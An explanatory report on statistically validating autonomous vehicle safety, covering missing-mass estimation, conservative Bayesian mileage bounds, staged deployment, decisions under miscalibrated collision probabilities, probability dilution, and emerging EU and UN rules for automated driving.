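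Heavy tails make the unseen share easier to estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate this share to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution, however much data it has. Good–Turing succeeds when the frequencies fall off roughly as a power law, because new types keep appearing and many have been seen exactly once, but it fails when they fall off geometrically, because hardly any such types remain to count. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that no other method can converge much faster for heavy tails. A developer still has to assume that the tail is heavy, since the data cannot prove it.

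A more serious limitation is that the share of encounters that are of new types does not show how much crash risk they add. Suppose 5% of hazardous encounters are of new types. If the car crashes in 1 in 100 of those and in 1 in 10,000 of the familiar ones, the new types cause 84% of all crashes. If the new types are no harder than the familiar ones, they cause 5%. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if it never came up during development. But the developer has no data on how the car handles types it has not met, and *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes, which are too rare to appear in the training data, to lottery jackpots.

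Counting crashes per mile avoids this difficulty, because the count includes crashes from hazards that were new to the car. Koopman's two vehicles have the same rate of surprises, so measuring that rate would take the same mileage for both. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, takes a similar approach. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it asks developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low. This testing has the same mileage problem as counting crashes.

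### Conservative Bayesian inference

Using evidence from before the road tests can reduce the mileage needed. Bayesian methods do this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over possible crash rates, and updating it with the test results. When the tests contain few or no crashes, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a fully specified one.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$, along with the lowest rate that is physically credible. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a claim that the rate is below $p$, after $n$ miles without a death, the worst prior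 puts probability $\theta$ on the rate $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. The miles needed for confidence $c$ are then

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

In the example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, $c$ is 95%, and the goal is a car 100 times safer.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
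| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 50% confident needs almost the same mileage as Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who is 95% confident needs no road test. The method shows how much of the claim depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, but it adds no evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could be defensible if a simple safety system without machine learning backs up the car's main software, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods. The same confidence would be hard to defend for a car whose safety depends on a learned risk model that nobody has tested in most conditions.

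With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 186 million miles without a death to support the claim that the fatality rate is below 4.12 per billion miles. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles. It is so large because they set the lowest credible rate at $10^{-15}$ per mile, and a car that safe would almost never have a fatal crash. Raising the lowest credible rate to $10^{-11}$ reduces the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles.

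Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs 19 million fatality-free miles in the new city. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million needed when starting afresh. Starting afresh takes fewer miles only because it assumes 90% confidence that the car meets the goal in the new city, which this assessor doesn't have. The same figures apply to a software update that the assessor believes is no worse than the old version.

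Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, instead give the old miles a reduced weight. With a weight of 0.3, for example, 69 million miles in the first city would count as about 21 million in the second. The claim then depends on whether the developer can justify the weight, and evidence for a weight on dry roads is of little use in choosing one for icy roads.

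### Splitting the claim into component rates

Another way to save mileage is to break a rare crash into more common steps. For each condition $c$, the developer estimates how many hazards the car meets per mile, $h_c$, how often it fails to respond to one, $q_c$, and how often such a failure ends in a serious crash, $r_c$. If $w_c$ is the condition's share of the miles, the crash rate is

$$\lambda=\sum_c w_c\,h_c\,q_c\,r_c$$

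Suppose a car meets a hazard every 10 miles, fails to respond to 1 in 10,000 of them, and has a serious crash in 1 in 50 of those failures. Its serious-crash rate is then 0.2 per million miles, and confirming that directly would take about 15 million miles without a serious crash. Showing that the car fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 hazards takes only 30,000 hazards without a failure, which the car meets in 300,000 miles. The hazard rate and the fraction of failures that lead to a serious crash have to come from other data.

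Popov, Strigini and colleagues built a more detailed model of this kind in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). It divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. Most of the published estimates are based on dozens to thousands of observations, but the estimate of how often a fast car at a junction has to start braking is based on only two.

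The saving depends on measuring each factor in the right conditions. Low sun can make other drivers brake and blind the car's camera at once, so a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic would be too low for such hazards. The sum also includes only hazards that the developer has thought of, and Popov and colleagues model only those that require braking. If the developer multiplies three separate 95% upper limits, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%.

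In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed many proposals for reducing test mileage. They found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Staged deployment

A company can also limit the harm from being wrong by starting with a few cars and adding more as they drive without a serious failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this approach called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability of completing the next stage without a failure, and the company makes that next stage short enough for the bound to be acceptable.

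Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car has no fault that could cause such a failure, and the fleet has driven $n$ miles without one. The worst case puts the remaining probability on whichever failure rate $x$ makes the next $m$ miles look most dangerous:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ miles})\ \ge\ \min_x\ \frac{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-x(n+m)}}{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-xn}}$$

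The result depends only on $\theta$ and on the length of the next stage relative to the miles already driven.

| Length of next stage | Lower bound, $\theta=50\%$ | Lower bound, $\theta=90\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of past miles | 97% | 99.6% |
| Equal to past miles | 83% | 97% |
| 10 times past miles | 60% | 93% |

Small steps are therefore fairly safe even for an assessor who is initially only 50% confident. After 10 million safe miles, a stage of 1 million miles has at most a 3% chance of a failure. For very long stages, the bound approaches $\theta$, so the long-term claim still depends on the prior.

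The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the previous ones. Adding cars on the same streets fits this assumption much better than adding a city, a season or a new software version. After such a change, the company should treat the first miles as an early stage again. It also has to be able to detect a failure and stop the fleet quickly, because the bound does not cover what happens after a failure.

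### Drawing up a coverage table

A developer can bring these calculations together in one table, with a row for each broad condition:

1. List the conditions in which the vehicle will drive before looking at the outcomes. Start from the operational design domain and add combinations that engineers expect to be difficult, such as rain at night.
2. Estimate each condition's share of the planned driving, which may differ from its share of the data.
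3. Enter the miles driven in each condition with the current software. List miles from older versions, other cities and simulation separately, with the assumption that justifies using them.
4. Count the hazards at each level of severity, counting each crash or near miss once however many video frames it fills.
5. Calculate the 95% upper limit of the rate, which is $3/n$ if there were no events, and compare it with a target set in advance.
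6. Enter the number of events the risk model predicted. If it is below about 10, the data cannot test the model's calibration in that condition.
7. Add a row for hazards that fit no condition, with the Good–Turing estimate from a coarse and a fine list of types.
8. For each row that misses the target, collect more data, justify borrowing evidence from elsewhere, or keep the vehicle out of that condition.

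Here is part of such a table for an imaginary fleet that has driven 20 million miles, with a target of one injury crash per million miles.

| Condition | Share of planned driving | Miles driven (millions) | Injury crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Meets target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60% | 14 | 7 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Dry, night | 25% | 5 | 3 | 1.55 | No |
| Rain | 10% | 0.98 | 0 | 3.1 | No |
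| Snow | 5% | 0.02 | 0 | 150 | No |
| All | 100% | 20 | 10 | 0.85 | Yes |

The fleet meets the target overall, but not in three of the four conditions. Weighting each row's limit by its share of the planned driving gives 8.8 crashes per million miles, of which snow accounts for 7.5. The 20,000 miles driven in snow are too few to rule out frequent crashes there, but they don't show that the cars crash often.

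If the company suspends its service in snow, the weighted limit falls to 1.3. Rain then needs about another 2 million crash-free miles to meet the target. Night driving needs more, about 18 million miles in total if crashes continue at the same rate, because the fleet's actual crash rate at night is closer to the target. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue that companies can cover the rarest scenarios only by working together, and describe a European project that lets developers search several scenario databases at once. Shared recordings can show which hazards occur in snow and how often, but not how this company's software would respond to them.

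## Acting on a risk probability that may be wrong

A vehicle often has to act on risk probabilities that nobody has been able to test properly. How much harm an error in a probability does depends on the decision that uses it.

### When braking is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability of a collision within three seconds if the car does not brake, $L$ the cost of the collision, and $B$ the cost of braking, which includes delay, discomfort and the chance that the car behind runs into it. If braking always prevents the collision, continuing costs $pL$ on average and braking costs $B$. The car should therefore brake when

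$$pL>B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac BL$$

If the collision costs 1,000 times as much as braking, the threshold is 0.001. If braking only lowers the collision probability from $p$ to $p'$, the car should brake when $p-p'>B/L$, so braking that prevents half of all collisions has a threshold of 0.002. (The formula compares braking now with never braking. A real car can also wait a moment and look again, which costs little while there is plenty of room to stop.)

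Suppose a car is set to brake when its model outputs a risk of 0.001, but the model understates every risk tenfold. The car then starts braking only when the true risk reaches 0.01. If the risk doubles every 0.3 seconds as the car approaches a pedestrian, the car brakes one second late. At 30 miles per hour, it travels 13 metres in that second.

If a car that brakes at an estimated risk of 0.001 understates the risk tenfold, it doesn't brake until the true risk reaches 0.01. Just before that point, continuing costs nearly ten times as much on average as braking. A tenfold overstatement makes the car brake when the true risk is only 0.0001, but it never wastes more than the cost of braking. Understating the risk is therefore the worse error in any one scene, though not always in total. Understatement costs 4.8 times as much as overstatement if every tenfold range of risk contains equally many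 scenes. If scenes instead become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in risk, overstatement costs 4.8 times as much.

### Errors that change the decision

A calibration error changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. If a car brakes when the risk exceeds 0.001, it continues along a quiet road whether the model's estimate is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and it brakes for a child in the road whether the estimate is 0.03 or 0.3.

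In the invented log, hazards are too rare for a score of 5 or 30 per million to justify hard braking, but slowing down slightly does much less harm. Suppose slowing down always prevents the hazard and does 1/50,000 as much harm as the hazard would. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the probability of the hazard exceeds a threshold of 20 per million. The last column gives the harm prevented minus the harm done by slowing down, in units of the harm done by slowing down once.

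| Risk assigned to scenes | Scenes in which the car slows | Hazards prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per million by day, 30 at night (correct) | 2 million | 60 | 1 million |
| Correct risks doubled | 2 million | 60 | 1 million |
| Correct risks halved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct risks multiplied by five | 10 million | 100 | −5 million |
| 10 per million for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 55 per million | 1 million | 20 | 0 |

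Doubling the risks does no harm here because each stays on the correct side of the threshold, but halving them removes the whole benefit. The model that assigns 10 per million to every scene is calibrated, yet it is as useless for this decision as the model with halved risks.

Testers should look most closely at scores near the threshold, because a modest error there can change what the car does. If the threshold is 0.001, they need about 10,000 independent scenes scored near 0.001 to expect 10 hazards, assuming the scores are correct.

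An error that affects every scene equally does no harm if the developer chooses the threshold from recorded outcomes instead of from the cost ratio. For example, the halved model assigns 15 per million at night, so it makes the right decisions with a threshold of 10 per million.

The decision depends on $pL/B$, so an error in the harm assigned to a collision or to braking matters as much as one in the probability. Estimating the probability to within 10% achieves little if the developer does not know whether a collision is 500 or 5,000 times as harmful as braking.

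### Limits on collision probability

Some planners impose a limit on the collision probability instead of weighing costs. Engineers call this a chance constraint:

$$P(C_t)\le\delta\quad\text{for every future time step }t$$

where $C_t$ is a collision at step $t$ and $\delta$ is the limit. This spares the developer from putting a price on injuries. However, a pure limit treats a risk of zero and one just below $\delta$ as equally acceptable, and when every path exceeds it, the planner needs a fallback, such as taking the least risky path.

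A limit on the collision probability at each step also allows a higher probability over a whole manoeuvre. A planner that looks two seconds ahead in steps of 0.05 seconds has 40 steps. With a 5% limit on each, the total collision probability could be 5% if all the steps involve the same possible collision, but much higher if they involve different ones. To guarantee a total of at most 5%, the developer has to divide the limit by 40, which gives 0.125% per step.

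Risk also accumulates over a drive. A car with a 0.001 probability of crashing in every three-second scene would crash about once every 50 minutes, so a limit of 0.001 per scene is tolerable only if the car's risk is almost always far below that.

### A robot in a crowded corridor

In a May 2026 study, Serfling and colleagues tested how such a planner behaves when its inputs are miscalibrated. They simulated a small wheeled robot, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, travelling 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. Twenty times a second, the planner generates 400 possible command sequences for the next two seconds. It gives each sequence a score that includes a penalty for predicted collision risk, rejects those above a hard limit, and averages the rest, giving more weight to sequences with lower scores. The robot carries out only the first command before the planner starts again.

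The planner receives uncertain estimates of the robot's own position and the pedestrians' future positions. Serfling and colleagues made the stated uncertainty of each estimate either too small (overconfident) or too large (underconfident), and ran each of the four combinations at least 100 times at three crowd densities. These are the results for the densest crowd.

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about robot's position | Reached goal | Average speed (m/s) | Predicted risk | Observed collision rate |
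|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.80 | 0.09% | 4.82% |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.80 | 0.04% | 5.31% |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 0.72 | 1.59% | 4.06% |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.80 | 0.76% | 4.83% |

The robot was slow but nearly always reached its goal when only the pedestrian uncertainty was inflated. Inflating both uncertainties lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 67.3%, made the robot faster, and halved the predicted risk.

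### Probability dilution

Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which very vague forecasts lower the calculated risk. The term comes from research on satellite collisions.

A simple case shows how it works. Suppose the robot heads straight for the place where it expects a pedestrian to be. The errors in their relative position follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in each direction, and a collision occurs if their centres come within $R$ of each other. The collision probability is then

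$$P=1-e^{-R^2/(2s^2)}$$

The table uses $R=0.8$ metres, the distance in the study, and adds a path that should pass 2 metres from the pedestrian.

| Standard deviation $s$ | Heading straight for the pedestrian | Passing 2 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 0.5% |
| 1.4 m | 15% | 5.9% |
| 4 m | 2.0% | 1.7% |

As uncertainty increases, the risk of the passing path rises and then falls. Once $s$ exceeds 2.5 metres, even the path aimed at the pedestrian meets a 5% limit.

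The 2% is correct if the robot's estimate of the pedestrian's position really is that uncertain. But a planner that receives only this number cannot distinguish a road that is known to be clear from one where the robot has lost track of a pedestrian. In the second case, the robot should slow down and look again, but a limit on collision probability does not require it to.

The experiment only partly supports this explanation. The lowest success rate, 47.3%, came from inflating the position uncertainty while making the pedestrian uncertainty too small. Inflating the position uncertainty therefore did harm and halved the predicted risk in both cases, so the effect does not require two inflated inputs. The setting that Serfling and colleagues changed also controls how the robot's software estimates its position, so the robot's actual position errors may have grown as well.

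It is also unclear which hard limit the planner used, because one equation in the paper rejects paths with a collision probability above 5% and another rejects those above 95%. If the planner used 95%, the limit would hardly ever have applied, and dilution must have had its effect through the penalty instead.

### Why even the cautious setting predicted too little

The predicted risk was lower than the observed collision rate in all 12 combinations of inputs and crowd density. Even in the setting with the highest predicted risk, the predicted collision rate was 1.59% of time steps and the observed rate was 4.06%. A risk estimate computed from underconfident inputs can therefore still be too low.

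Part of this gap may come from two different definitions of a collision. According to the published formula, the planner counts a collision if the pedestrian is inside a square 0.8 metres wide around the robot. The evaluation counts one if their centres are less than 0.8 metres apart, which means the pedestrian is inside a circle 1.6 metres wide, with about three times the area. When positions are very uncertain, using the circle in the planner would roughly triple the predicted risk, from 1.59% to about 5%, slightly more than the observed rate.

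The averages also exclude runs in which the robot failed to reach its goal, which were a third of the total when both uncertainties were too large. Successful runs include time steps that count as collisions, so reaching the goal does not mean the robot drove safely.

The percentages do not apply to cars. The robot was in a "collision" about 4% of the time, while a human driver has one about every 17,000 hours. The study also tested only the predicted risk for the next 0.05 seconds, in which the robot moves at most 5 centimetres. A car at 30 miles per hour moves 67 centimetres in that time and needs about 15 metres to stop even with firm braking, so a warning only 0.05 seconds ahead would come far too late.

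The mathematics of dilution applies to any planner that calculates risk from overlapping position forecasts, including a car's. A car can usually locate itself using landmarks, which the featureless corridor lacked, so uncertainty about other road users is probably the greater concern. A forecast of a pedestrian's position three seconds ahead can easily cover several metres.

### Using an upper bound

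When data are sparse, the developer can replace the estimated risk with an upper confidence bound. Suppose a log contains 1,000 independent scenes with a cyclist ahead in heavy rain, none of which ended in a hazard, and the threshold for braking is 0.001. If the car used the observed frequency of zero, it would never brake for the cyclist. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003, so a car using this bound would always brake in such scenes until the log contained 3,000 of them without a hazard.

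The case for a bound is that it errs on the safe side and relaxes by itself as data accumulate. The objection is that the car pays for this caution in unnecessary braking. Expected cost depends on the average of the plausible risks, which here is well below the bound. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate such an average for sensor failures. They start by treating all failure probabilities as equally plausible, and with $k$ failures in $n$ trials they get

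$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For the cyclist, this gives 1/1,002, almost exactly the threshold. Using 0.003 instead has the same effect on the decision as tripling the penalty for a collision. That may be reasonable, especially since starting with all probabilities equally plausible is itself arbitrary, but the developer should be open about the choice.

The bound must also apply to the final risk, not the inputs. For the path that passes 2 metres from the pedestrian, the largest plausible spread, 4 metres, gives a risk of 1.7%, but the highest risk over all spreads up to 4 metres is 5.9%. A planner that needs an upper bound therefore has to search the whole range of spreads for the highest risk.

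### Keeping a fixed distance

A fixed physical margin needs no probability. For example, the developer might require the car to be able to stop before it reaches anyone in its path. At 30 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 22 metres to stop. Engineers can test such a rule on a track, and it stays equally strict when a forecast becomes vague.

However, choosing the margin requires assumptions about the road. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the same car needs almost 100 metres. A margin for the worst case would make the car nearly unusable in city traffic, where pedestrians constantly stand within a few metres of its path. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that very cautious driving sacrifices mobility, so developers have to accept some risk. Keeping a stopping distance also doesn't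 protect the vehicle from being hit from the side by a car that runs a red light.

It works best as a backstop. The learned probability can make the car more cautious than the margin requires, but never less.

### Driving in fewer places

If the data contain no snow, the developer can keep the car out of snow. Werling and colleagues describe BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This restriction removes many hazards, so the developer doesn't have to estimate their probabilities. The low speed also makes the remaining crashes less severe, because a car at 60 km/h has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 120 km/h.

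Restricting the car to one domain makes it less useful, and it gathers no experience outside that domain. The car also has to recognise the domain's boundary. Rain can turn to snow during a trip, so the developer still needs evidence about how the car behaves until it can stop safely or hand over to a driver.

### Refusing to use the number

A developer may decide that a probability is too poorly supported to use. Not using it keeps people from treating a figure such as 0.0004 as more certain than the data justify. The score may still help rank scenes, for example to decide which recordings engineers should examine first.

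The car must act even when its risk estimate may be wrong. If it maintains its speed, it acts as though the risk were below the threshold, and if it brakes, as though the risk were above it. Disregarding the estimate therefore makes sense only if the car has a default action, such as slowing down whenever a separate monitor detects an unfamiliar scene. If the monitor flags too many scenes, the car will repeatedly obstruct traffic, which creates other risks.

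The choice between these options depends on how much data the developer has for a condition. With no examples, the upper bound on risk is so high that the car would avoid the condition anyway, so excluding it is simpler. With a few thousand examples, a bound can let the car drive cautiously while it collects more. The fixed margin is useful in either case, because the model may be wrong in conditions that the developer believes are well covered.

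### Comparing injury rates before release

The decision to release a vehicle also depends on uncertain risks, but it concerns the whole fleet. A common criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that the vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers would in the same driving. A cautious version requires the upper confidence limit of the fleet's injury rate, $U$, to satisfy

$$U\le\frac{\lambda_{\text{human}}}{k}$$

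where $k$ is a safety factor. With $k=1$, the fleet only has to match human drivers. Some developers and assessors choose a higher value to allow for errors in the comparison.

Showing that a vehicle matches Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes takes 14 million crash-free test miles, and applying a factor of 10 raises that to 143 million.

There are good reasons to add a safety margin. A calibration test with 10 predicted events has a 16% chance of failing to detect that the true risk is twice the prediction, and the two published human injury rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of about five. A twofold margin would cover the first error but not the second.

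The argument against a large factor is that people also die when a safer fleet is delayed. Suppose a fleet has injury crashes half as often as human drivers but is kept off the road because it fails a criterion with $k=3$. If humans drive those 100 million miles instead, at Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million, there will be about 190 more injury crashes. However, this calculation assumes that the halved rate is correct, and the safety factor is there because that rate may be wrong.

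To reduce the mileage that such a comparison needs, Werling and colleagues combine the failure rates of separate components. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The formula for $\hat p$ gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, and if the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors fail together is

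$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3\approx1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinded two of them together in 1 encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be ten times higher, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, arguing that a camera, a laser sensor and a radar work differently. They also warn they chose their numbers for clarity rather than realism.

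### What European rules ask for

European regulators compare automated vehicles with a good driver instead of an average one. Nolte and colleagues examined UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that can hand control back to a human driver, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that don't need one. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Both regulations allow some risk to remain, but neither defines risk.

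This is a stricter standard than the average injury rate, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. If careless drivers account for 10% of miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful ones, the average rate is 1.4 times the careful drivers' rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than average would have a positive risk balance but would still crash 12% more often than a careful driver.

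The EU regulation also requires documents from the manufacturer because, according to its preamble on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex for performance tests to be enough. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime, and must have a safety management system.

### The new UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in two votes. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the rules are identical but fall under two treaties. Members of the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved by other members. The United States, Canada and China are not members, but they voted for the version under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

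Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the 1998 version Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The regulation does not automatically become national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of such a regulation, or to tell the UN forum why it cannot.

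The 1958 version, provisionally numbered 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30. The draft will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object within six months. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

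The new rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says the evidence comes from simulation, track tests and road tests. Authorities can demand further tests, and manufacturers must show their simulations are credible. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass marks.

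A manufacturer whose car brakes based on a learned risk probability would therefore have to justify that probability in its safety case. It could choose evidence that suits its system, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently.

The choice of human comparison is also open. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, using crash data, a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, and no approach would count as better in advance. The resulting standards could differ considerably. For example, a reference driver who only brakes hard in an emergency sets a lower standard than one who slows early when a ball rolls into the road. GlobalAutoRegs records that the working party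 was still reviewing a revised version of the guidance at its meeting of September 14–18, 2026.
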